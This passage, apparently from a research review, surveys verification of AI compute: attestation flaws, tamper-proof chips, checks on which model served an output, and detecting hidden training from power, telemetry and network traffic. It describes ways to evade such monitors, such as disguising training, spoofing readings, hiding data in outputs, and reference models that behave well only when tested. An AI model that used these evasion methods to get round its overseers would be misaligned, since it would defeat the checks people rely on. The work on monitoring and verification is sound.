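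Her main worry is that the makers control the keys. Anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can produce valid reports for software that never ran, without possessing the chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so China would have to trust that the US government had not obtained their help. The United States would have to trust chips that had spent years in Chinese buildings. Several parties could share the certification, or engineers could derive each key from tiny physical variations in the chip instead of having the maker supply it, but neither change would fix the chips already in data centres.

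Gloria Z considers the security problems "numerous and fixable". That is plausible for software flaws, but updates can't always fix physical weaknesses, and Intel and AMD have declined to address TEE.fail. She also writes that nobody has a settled way to account for all the computation in a data centre. Running a second virtual machine exploits this gap. The AViD organisers conclude that attestations from inside an adversary's data centre probably aren't enough on their own if that adversary is a state.

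Attestation is therefore more useful to an auditor with legal powers than to a rival government. The auditor can inspect the site, interview staff and ask a court to punish forgery. A regulated company that forges reports also needs its engineers to keep the secret.

### Chips that both sides could inspect

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes new hardware for the harder case. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would check everything that enters or leaves. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could also disable the AI chip permanently.

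The proposal addresses several of the weaknesses above. The enclosure would contain the chip's memory, making it much harder for the building's owner to mount a physical attack. The guarantee processor's developers would publish its full design, so both sides could inspect it. All of the AI chip's work would pass through this processor, so an operator could not hide a second virtual machine from it. Processors on different chips could combine their records and certify that a training run stayed below a FLOP limit without revealing the exact total. They could also certify that nobody had used a given set of chips for any run above the limit, a claim about undeclared training that today's attestations don't support.

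The hardware doesn't exist yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they acknowledge unsolved technical problems and expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by a state's best laboratories, and current products fail to meet a much lower standard. Publishing the design wouldn't prove that a factory followed it, so the rivals would also have to monitor manufacturing together.

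The system would cover only chips that contain it, not the millions already in use. Whoever controls its firmware would also have considerable power. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might stop working unless their owners install an update every few months, and that a group of states could jointly control the rules. A country that depends on such chips might fear that the other states would use an update to switch its chips off.

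### How the trust compares with a zero-knowledge proof

A prover can generate a zero-knowledge proof on any hardware, in its own building, and the verifier doesn't have to trust either. The verifier relies on mathematical assumptions, a correct description of the computation, and checking software that it can read and run on its own machines. Flaws in that software can let false proofs through, as the Zcash case showed, but engineers can correct the code. A verifier can't inspect the inside of a finished chip the way it can read this software.

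The proof, however, only links one answer to one set of weights. An attestation also covers the software around the model, including its logs, its filters and, in some pilots, an evaluator's private test. Attestation can protect users' data from the operator too, and it slows the service by a few percent if the software suits it.

A service could combine attestation with proofs by attesting all its machines and proving a small random sample of the conversations it has committed to. An operator with a stolen key could forge every attestation but couldn't produce valid proofs for answers from the wrong model. If it gave such answers on a large scale, the sample would probably expose it.

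## Experiments that test which model produced an output

A safety evaluation no longer applies if the company serves a different model from the one tested, or a modified copy of it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

Services often run something other than the reference model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the tested services for Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights. Karvonen and colleagues report that Moonshot AI checked companies serving its Kimi K2 model and found that some of their versions were only 61% to 72% similar to the official one in how they used tools. The cause can be a bug rather than fraud. One bug in Anthropic's own service sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went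 undetected for weeks.

The most direct check is recomputation, in which the verifier runs the recorded prompt through its own copy of the model and compares the answers. But an honest service can fail this check.

### Why honest answers differ

Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a 235-billion-weight model 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises their explanation, which is that a server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the chip's software adds numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks. Different chips and software add further variation, as does the way mixture-of-experts models assign tokens to sub-networks.

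Engineers can remove much of this variation by fixing the order of operations whatever the batch size, though this slows inference somewhat. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating text at full speed, replaying it in a fixed order, and rolling back any tokens that don't match. But *Vosti* (2026) found mismatches in the deterministic modes of two popular inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, after varying conditions such as the batch size and the reuse of earlier results. It also presents an inference system that passed all 5,488 exact comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. The system in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gives identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for the model's linear layers.

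The verifier could instead leave the server's rounding unchanged and imitate it. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips round and order their additions, and reproduces their matrix products exactly on an ordinary processor. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) does the same for language model inference on several Nvidia chips, without slowing the server. The verifier needs the right records of how the server ran the request, and the server's software must avoid certain operations whose order isn't fixed.

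Exact recomputation matters most against a prover who would exploit a tolerance for rounding differences. Cankaya's examples include hiding messages in the text and adding extra work to a batch. Exact recomputation can reveal an unreported item in the batch because the item can change the rounding errors.

### Scoring the differences

Most services don't yet offer exact recomputation, so Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, which measures how far an answer departs from the expected one. Token-DiFR has to account for deliberate randomness as well as rounding, because language models normally pick each token partly at random. The provider and verifier therefore agree on a seed, a number that determines all the random choices.

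At each position, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The server adds noise generated from the seed, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier later feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass and generates the same noise. For each token the provider sent, it then computes

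score = highest total − total of the token sent.

Suppose the verifier's logits for "cat" and "dog" are 5.0 and 4.6, and the noise adds 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the expected token is "dog". The score is 0 if the provider sent "dog" and 0.3 if it sent "cat". Rounding on an honest server usually changes the token only when the totals are almost equal, so most of its scores are 0 and the rest tend to be small. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages them over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from servers it knows to be honest.

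The team tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. All three are small by current standards. For each model, it generated answers to 2,000 prompts on honest servers with different chips and settings, and on servers with a deliberate fault. One fault was quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and computation.

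The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The figures show how well the average scores separate faulty batches of tokens from honest ones when at most 1% of honest batches may be falsely flagged. A figure of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
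| Weights in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored keys and values in 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The team's main result is near-perfect detection of 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but without limiting false alarms to 1%. With that limit, detection takes about 1,000 tokens, or a page or two of text. The method missed the small change in sampling temperature because variation between honest providers' chips masked it. When the verifier used the same type of chip and the same software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault.

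A false-alarm rate of 1% is high for repeated checks. If a provider uses the 4-bit model for one conversation in ten, a verifier who samples 44 long conversations has a 99% chance of including at least one from that model. But if the provider is honest, the verifier has a 36% chance of wrongly flagging at least one conversation. The verifier would have to recheck any flagged conversations on matching hardware, or set a stricter threshold and collect more tokens.

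The 1% figure also holds only for the kinds of honest server the verifier used to set the threshold. When the team ran the unmodified Qwen3-30B-A3B in a different software package, from HuggingFace, its mean score was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit model. Both figures exclude tokens that the sampling settings ruled out. The team judged the difference too large to count as noise and excluded the package from its main results. For every real service, someone has to decide which differences count as noise, and a provider accused of cheating would dispute that decision.

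A small audit in November 2025 had the same problem. The team sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public Llama 3.1 8B services, with random sampling switched off so that no seed was needed. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference and SiliconFlow's to an 8-bit version, as each company advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. A high divergence score therefore shows that a service differs from the reference in some way, but not that its weights are different.

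Token-DiFR requires the verifier to hold the model's weights. Customers can use it to check open models, and developers can check their own services, but customers can't use it to check closed models. The verifier must also know the seed and the sampling code. If it checks only answers generated without randomness, a provider can serve those from the right model and everything else from a cheaper one. The provider must also be unable to choose the seed after seeing the prompt, or it could try seeds until it got an answer it liked. Even with a fixed seed, the provider can still choose between nearly tied tokens, though this gives it little room to manipulate the answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of check against an attacker who steals weights by hiding them in ordinary answers.

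### Checking the numbers inside the model

A slightly altered model often picks the same token as the original, which is why Token-DiFR needs so many tokens. Comparing the numbers inside the model can detect the difference with far fewer. In TOPLOC, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the model's last hidden layer and sends them in compressed form. The verifier reruns the text through the model and compares the results with the provider's record. TOPLOC uses one threshold for all models, which Karvonen and colleagues found too coarse to catch quantisation.

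An alternative, Activation-DiFR, compresses all the layer's numbers into a few random combinations. With false alarms limited to 1%, it perfectly distinguished the 4-bit Qwen3-30B-A3B from the original using four tokens. When the provider used A100 chips and the verifier used H200s, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect 8-bit keys and values, while TOPLOC needed 32 for the same accuracy.

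Both methods require the verifier to hold the weights, and neither shows that the model wrote the text. A provider could write the answer with another model, or by hand, then run the text through the right model and submit genuine internal numbers. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider would have no financial motive to do this, since it has to run the right model anyway. But they also note that a model often reads finished text three to five times as fast as it writes it. A provider whose substitute model needs very little computing could still save more than half of the total. The argument also doesn't apply to a provider who wants to change what the answers say.

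SVIP lets users check which model produced an output without access to the model's weights. The provider returns internal numbers from the model, and the user tests them on a specially trained task that depends on a secret issued by a trusted intermediary. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that every model needs its own trained task. A provider can also pose as a user and try to work out the secrets, so the intermediary has to keep replacing them.

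Anchuri and colleagues propose a lighter version of a cryptographic proof that takes milliseconds to produce, compared with minutes for a full zero-knowledge proof. The provider, which alone holds the weights, commits to them in advance. For each answer, it also commits to every number the model computed. The verifier then picks a random path through the network, from an output back to the input. At each layer on the path, the provider reveals one number, the numbers that feed into it and the weights that connect them, and the verifier redoes the sum. The path has to run through the whole network because checks at random points would often miss a substitution. The team found that two models' internal numbers tend to differ mainly in the later layers.

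In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method distinguished every pair of models whose outputs differed substantially. Three kinds of attempt to forge the internal numbers also failed. Small changes are much harder to detect, however. If the provider changes one number in a layer of width 4,096, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of detecting it, and the verifier would need about 19,000 paths for a 99% chance. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

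The method isn't zero-knowledge either. Each path through a model like Llama-2-7B, with 32 layers of width 4,096, reveals more than 130,000 weights, so frequent audits would gradually leak the model. The team suggests ways to hide the weights and expects the modified method to still be much faster than existing proofs.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that uses a TEE to check both inference and fine-tuning while the weights stay with the provider. The provider divides the model's layers into blocks, stores the numbers that pass between them and sends the client hashes of those numbers. The client later picks a block, and a TEE on the provider's side recomputes it and reports only whether the result agrees within a rounding tolerance. The TEE never has to hold more than one block at a time, so an ordinary processor's TEE is enough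 even for a large model.

A cheating provider could run the approved model up to the last block and falsify only that block. In a model with eight blocks, each random check would have a one-in-eight chance of finding the false block, so 35 checks on answers falsified this way would catch at least one with 99% probability. Jin and colleagues do not try to defend against attacks on the TEE itself.

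### Tests that need only an API

An outsider can also test a model without the provider's help by sending questions through its API, the interface that programs use to reach it. Gao and colleagues compare a large sample of the answers with a sample from a trusted copy. A test by Zhu and colleagues generates about 100 reference answers per prompt on a local copy of the model, but it can't reliably tell an 8-bit version from the original. *One Token Is Enough* relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. When asked for a random number, each model produces some numbers more often than others, in its own pattern, so many one-token answers together can identify it.

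These tests have become cheap. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest services it tested. With a few hundred requests, it could detect a provider that substituted another model for 10% of requests. Those few hundred requests cost cents, and scoring the answers locally took a few minutes of computing.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* uses a geometric property of models instead. The logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens always lie on a high-dimensional ellipse specific to that model. It is practically impossible to produce such numbers without the model's weights, but a verifier can check them without the full weights. The test requires the API to reveal the probabilities, and a provider who holds the weights of both models can still show a tester the right one.

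Every test of this kind has that weakness if the provider can recognise the auditor's account or prompts. API tests are therefore useful against careless providers, and against resellers like those that *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) investigates, whose customers often can't tell where their answers come from. They are much less useful against a developer that expects to be tested.

### Prototypes

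The engineering company Amodo is building a pilot system that combines DiFR with network taps on a rack of H200 chips. DiFR can only check the requests and answers it receives, and the taps supply an independent record of them. At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a recomputation prototype designed to handle non-determinism. Another session covered how to log a model's inputs and outputs securely so that a verifier could sample and rerun them later.

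Anthropic has gone furthest in a live service. In April 2026 it committed to building, by 30 September, a prototype of "provable inference", which would tie each output to a specific set of weights. According to its *Previous goals*, Anthropic wants this because very capable attackers might one day break in and modify its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals.

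On 19 October, an update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that the prototype runs on production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company also began signing all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one extremely rare, harmless error. It now calls the work "inference verification" because it thinks that several methods could give the assurance it wants and that "provable" suggests too narrow an approach.

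A signature shows that nobody altered a token after a machine signed it, but not which weights the machine used. The prototype checks the weights separately, but the update doesn't explain how, or how often the check would miss a substitution. The verifier here is also Anthropic, defending against intruders. An outside auditor would need evidence that holds even if the company running the servers is cheating. FlashProve, the proof system that Anthropic introduced a month later, comes closer to providing such evidence.

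### What a match leaves open

All these methods compare a service with a reference model, and a perfect match shows only that the two agree. An evaluator's findings about the reference then apply to the live service, but the service also shares any flaws the evaluator missed. If the reference has a hidden backdoor, or behaves well only when it detects a test, the verified copy will too.

The reference also has to include more than the weights. In DiFR, it covers the numerical precision and sampling settings, but the verifier takes the prompt from a record. Many companies put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. If a provider adds an instruction to ignore the usual safety rules and includes it in the record, the verifier reruns the same text and finds a perfect match. If the verifier uses the approved system prompt instead, the scores will probably rise,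 as they did for Cerebras and DeepInfra, but it won't know why. For the verifier to find out, the provider has to commit to the system prompt in advance.

A service may also route each request to one of several models, for instance sending easy questions to a small one. Every answer could then match a committed model even if the evaluator had tested only the largest. The provider would also have to commit to the routing rule, and the verifier would have to check that the service followed it.

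Tool use is harder to verify. When a model searches the web or runs a program, the result becomes part of its input, and recomputing the output doesn't check whether that input was genuine. The provider can commit to its list of tools and their code, but it can't commit in advance to what a website will return. To confirm that search results were genuine, a verifier needs evidence from outside the model, such as a signed copy of the page.

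## Experiments that tell training from inference

A rule might let a company keep serving its existing models but forbid it to train new ones. To check such a rule, a verifier has to know what kind of work the chips are doing. Matching a service's answers to a committed model isn't enough, because other chips in the same building may not be serving customers. Researchers have looked for signs of training in the electricity the chips draw and the data that passes between them, both of which an outsider can monitor at a known site.

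### The trace that training leaves

Inference consists of a forward pass alone. A training step follows the forward pass with a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, and then an update to the weights. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so a chip's power draw briefly dips.

Training on many chips adds a slower rhythm to the power draw. The chips all compute, then all exchange gradients, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a published model of this cycle in which a step takes about a second and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. A chatbot's servers start and finish requests at different times, so their power draw varies without a shared rhythm.

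### Measurements on single chips

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings per second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering training and inference with 17 open models, plus 25 other workloads such as sorting numbers or sitting idle. Their detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in its own training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The weight update was the most recognisable part of training.

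Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing the detector on each one after training it on examples of the other three. It recognised three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule aimed at the dip from the weight update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. That result is weaker evidence about new disguises, because they wrote the rule for the disguise that the detector had recognised least reliably. All four disguises cut the speed of training, by 28% to 69%, so a run that would have taken 100 days would take between 139 and 326.

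The results of this experiment come from a single chip, and the inference was unusually simple. The models only read text and never generated answers token by token, which is much of what a chatbot does. Every training recording contained a complete weight update by design, but if a large run took ten seconds per step, about half of all five-second recordings would miss the update.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) covered far more hardware in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* by using the sensors Nvidia builds into its chips. Once a second, they read nine counters, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their detector distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. When they left one GPU model out of the detector's training data, it still classified undisguised work on that GPU correctly at least 99% of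 the time.

Rahman and Tajdari also ran five rounds in which they invented disguises and then retrained the detector on them. It recognised every disguise once it had seen examples. It averaged 92% against kinds it had never seen, but between 43% and 87% when the disguise's designer had studied the detector's internals. The detector recognised at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, which was easier to detect than training on one.

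All of these figures depend on the readings being genuine, but the readings reach the verifier through software that the operator controls, so the operator could fake them. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari call for tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and attested monitoring software. The scheme would then depend on the kind of protected hardware that researchers have repeatedly broken. The current probe avoids this problem because the verifier owns it, but someone has to install it beside the chip and guard it.

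### One meter for a whole site

A power meter on the cable that feeds a building would be much easier to install and protect, but the rhythm of training may not be visible there. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one where a large training run drew 90% of the power used for AI and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background. For comparison, they simulated the same site with inference in place of the large run.

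Their detector looks for a beat of about one cycle per second and follows it as it speeds up or slows down, using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, it detected undisguised training in at least 96% of five-minute windows. The tracking matters because slow or overheating chips make the beat drift. A simpler test that looks for a fixed beat detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of runs with moderate drift.

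The meter can be basic, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, so an ordinary meter that records usage every few minutes is too slow.

The detector still found every training run when training drew only a fifth of the site's AI power. Kimpson and colleagues did not test smaller shares, which matter at large sites. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a training run using 10,000 of them could reach the EU's training-compute threshold in about a month.

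Only one of the eight simulated kinds of concealment substantially evaded the detector. Its most effective form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but in a small training experiment it needed 93% more compute to reach the same loss. Another form hid 55% of windows and needed 267% more compute. When the verifier pooled a whole day's windows, it caught 87% of the runs that used the first form and all of those that used the second.

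Watching for longer than a day would add little, because the evidence had stopped accumulating for nearly all of the runs that escaped detection. The chance of escape also varied a lot from run to run, so an operator who knew why might escape more often than the 13% average. The cost of hiding a run is also uncertain, because Kimpson and colleagues measured it on a model with only 30 million weights. If their result holds at larger scale, a $100 million run would cost about $193 million to hide. That might deter a company, but perhaps not a state that badly wanted the model.

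### Three false alarms a day

Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when measurements are checked every few minutes. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so one meter at an honest site would produce about three false alarms a day, and a hundred meters would produce almost 300. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly flagged 3.06% of work that wasn't training. If that rate applied to every 30-second window, each chip would produce about 88 false alarms a day.

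The verifier must therefore pool many windows before it acts. Suppose it opens an inquiry only when at least ten windows in a day raise an alarm. If the errors are independent, an honest site will reach ten on fewer than one day in a thousand. A training run that goes undetected in 93% of windows will raise about 20 alarms a day and reach ten on more than 99% of days. Kimpson and colleagues use a more refined running score, which lets the verifier stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Their score gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days at honest sites.

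Pooling removes only random errors, and some legitimate activity also produces a regular beat. Processing large batches of requests in lockstep may produce one, and the power-management system inside an A100 does. A site with such a beat could trigger alarms in most windows every day, and pooling would make the verifier more confident in a false accusation. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known beats for each site, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments. Permitted fine-tuning would also set off the detector. After an alarm, a verifier therefore has good reason to ask the operator for records, but only weak grounds for declaring a violation.

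### How much work the electricity bill allows

The rhythm shows that something like training is going on, but not how much. Total energy looks like a natural measure of that, since every operation uses some. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham work out how much undeclared computation a trusted energy reading can rule out:

hidden operations ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × D + ΔE] / r_hidden

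Here D is the number of declared operations, r_max and r_min are the most and least energy each one could plausibly have used, ΔE is the uncertainty about idle power and other overheads, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

On an A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. The verifier has to accept any energy total consistent with that range as honest. Even if it knows the declared number format, it can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in that format. (The figure can exceed 1 because chips run faster in some formats than in others.) In a test on a real chip, the team hid work equal to 0.41 of the capacity without using more energy than an honest workload could.

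The limit falls to 0.059 under extra assumptions, including that the verifier reruns the declared work on its own chips and knows the clock speed of the operator's chips. Nobody can yet measure that speed reliably from outside. If the 0.059 figure applied to 100,000 H100s, which Kimpson and colleagues have not shown, the hidden share could still perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks.

### Capping the traffic between servers

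Network traffic distinguishes training from inference more sharply than power use does. Copies of a model in training have to share gradients at every step, while copies that serve customers barely need to communicate. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one set of gradients takes up 1.34 terabytes, so a server that sends and receives a set every ten seconds moves about 270 gigabytes per second. A rack of 72 inference chips, each generating 10,000 tokens per second, needs to send only 1.4 megabytes per second.

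A verifier could therefore cap the traffic between racks at a level that suits inference. At 1.4 megabytes per second, a single set of R1's gradients would take 11 days to send, and a training run needs many thousands of such sets.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic between two connected servers with two A100s each. Training averaged about 1 gigabyte per second, and text inference about 10 kilobytes per second. They propose a cap of 1 megabyte per second for a cluster like theirs. Image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes per second, close to that cap, so the right cap depends on the service as well as the number of chips.

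They also tested a training method designed for slow connections. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still reached 150 to 200 megabytes per second and were easy to spot. A hard cap of 1 megabyte per second would be less decisive. Sending 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours under the cap, while the ordinary run moved its data in roughly an hour and a half at about 2 gigabytes per second. The cap would slow this kind of training by a factor of about 20, and researchers are working to reduce the method's traffic further.

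The prototype has other gaps. Its monitor runs on the operator's own servers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeds the cap, so honest operators need an exception. Training that fits inside one rack never crosses the capped connection. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from the company Lucid Computing, addresses some of these gaps. Its design divides the chips into small groups, limits each group's traffic in proportion to its number of chips, and sends customers' requests to groups at random, which makes it harder to coordinate a training run across several groups.

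Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for traffic caps, because the model spends most of its time generating attempts at a task, which is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a developer could generate these attempts under the cap with little loss of efficiency if as little as 5% of its computing were at sites the verifier didn't know about. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave the same question open.

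### Taps and memory wipes

A cap limits how much data leaves a cluster, but to check what the data is, the verifier needs a network tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world, which would hash everything that passes. An auditor could later pick some of the hashes, and the operator would have to send the data behind them to a secure facility for checking, for instance by rerunning the model.

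Neither side has to rely on a processor supplied by the other. Simple optical splitters copy the light in the cables, and the two sides generate random numbers jointly, using a protocol similar to a coin toss. A gateway removes information that an operator might hide in the traffic's timing or headers. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. An operator could still hide data in the answers themselves. DiFR reduces this problem, and Cankaya's exact recomputation is meant to solve it.

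Taps are meant to stop the results of undisclosed work from getting out, but the work can still continue inside, where a model in training could keep improving for weeks. Memory wipes would interrupt that work. In *Memory Wipes*, a post on Amodo's blog, samdorey describes a version in which the verifier sends enough random numbers to fill all of a machine's memory, then checks that the machine stored them. Random numbers can't be compressed, so they leave no room for anything else. The post estimates that this would take about 43 minutes for one compute tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, not counting permanent storage such as solid-state drives.

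A daily wipe would take about 3% of the tray's time. If a cap also limited each rack to sending out 1.4 megabytes per second, a rack could send only 121 gigabytes between wipes, less than a tenth of one set of R1's gradients. A rack used for training could then neither keep its progress nor pass most of it on. But this works only if the operator can't keep a copy on the drives, which take much longer to overwrite than the main memory. The verifier would have to remove the drives from the racks or wipe them too.

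### Is there a general test for training?

An auditor who reruns recorded work must still decide whether the program was training a model, and no test can do this for every program. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. An operator could submit code so obscure that nobody could tell what it was for.

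The verifier can avoid this problem by letting the operator run only inference programs and models approved in advance, and rejecting everything else until someone has reviewed it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do much the same for training specifications. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, includes a rule that would require developers to get approval for every AI system before deploying it, even internally. But honest developers would have to wait for a review whenever they changed their software, and someone would have to see the new code.

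*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to judge the program. The developer first commits to a frozen set of weights and code. The developer's work is compartmentalised if everything that leaves the cluster can be split into small pieces, and the frozen weights and code can reproduce each piece from a small input with limited computation. Inference has this property because each answer depends only on the model and one conversation.

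Suppose the limits allow for a conversation of a million tokens with a trillion-weight model that uses all its weights for every token. The input is 2 to 3 megabytes, and the computation is about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, three million times as much. The developer can't avoid the computation limit by splitting the run into short steps, because each step needs the weights that the previous step produced. Those weights aren't among the frozen files, so they count as input. At one byte per weight, they take up a terabyte, several hundred thousand times what the input limit allows.

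Reuter and colleagues argue that no frontier training run could pass their protocols, even with an algorithm designed for the purpose. The margins are wide enough to make this plausible, although compression would narrow them. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning would pass, because it is inference. But to benefit from the training, the developer would have to replace the frozen weights repeatedly as the model improved, and each replacement would require a new commitment that the verifier could question.

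### What the verifier learns about the operator

These methods differ greatly in how much they give away.

| Method | What the verifier receives | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Current probe | A detailed recording from one chip | The model's design, possibly its weights or users' text |
| Chip counters | Nine readings a second | Memory use and patterns of work |
| Site meter | Power draw, at least twice a second | The site's size, and the timing and step length of training runs |
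| Traffic cap | The volume of data sent | How busy the service is |
| Network taps | Hashes, and results of audits | Little to the verifier directly, but customers' data enters the audit facility |
| Memory wipe | The random numbers it supplied | The amount of memory |

The current probe is the most intrusive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover the designs and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text from how mixture-of-experts models route tokens. The operator could ask for a detector that runs on site and releases only its result. The verifier could also record much less data, since the detector was still about 95% accurate at 1/256 of the original sampling rate.

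Rahman and Tajdari describe their counters as privacy-preserving because the counters don't read weights or data. This protects privacy only partly, since Kimpson and colleagues point to experiments in which software running on the same machine as a model worked out the model's design from power and energy counters. Rahman and Tajdari did not test how much a rival could learn from one set of readings per second.

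Most of the risk with taps is in the audit facility, where customers' prompts and the developer's code may have to appear in readable form. A regulator could protect that facility by law, but two rival states would each worry about what information the other's equipment took out of it. Reuter and colleagues aim to avoid this problem by designing protocols that don't require the developer to reveal confidential information.

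## Pilots that certify evaluation results, and what a certified score means

Most outside evaluations require one side to trust the other with a secret, because either the developer sees the questions or the evaluator receives the weights. With a trusted execution environment, both sides can send their files to the same protected machine and receive only the result. Researchers have tried this since 2024, first with stand-ins for the secret files and then with real ones.

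### The 2024 rehearsal

The non-profit OpenMined ran the first trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a setting in which Anthropic wants to protect a model and the Institute wants to protect a biology test. Neither organization supplied a real secret for the trial, which used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of the test.

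Each side first shared a mock version of its file, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mocks to write the evaluation code. Both organisations then read and approved all the code, and could check the attestation from the protected machine. The machine was in Microsoft's cloud and had an AMD processor and an H100 GPU. The real files went to it over an encrypted channel. It ran the model on the questions, sent the results only to the researcher who had started the job, and shut down.

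With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

The trial left out the hardest parts. Its code revealed the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. The trial also used only five questions on one chip, which reveals little about how a large evaluation would go. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* concedes that the trial missed its central milestone, because neither organisation had anything confidential at stake. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, went beyond what the trial had shown by arguing that developers and evaluators could apply the approach "at scale today", though not to protect state secrets from a great power.

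### A secret test on a secret model

The pilots moved on to real secrets in August 2026, when two evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, on questions that Google was not supposed to see. One was AVERI, a research institute that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched that January. It used prompts that no model had processed, from a reserve held for AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, among other dangers. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, wrote its own prompts to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

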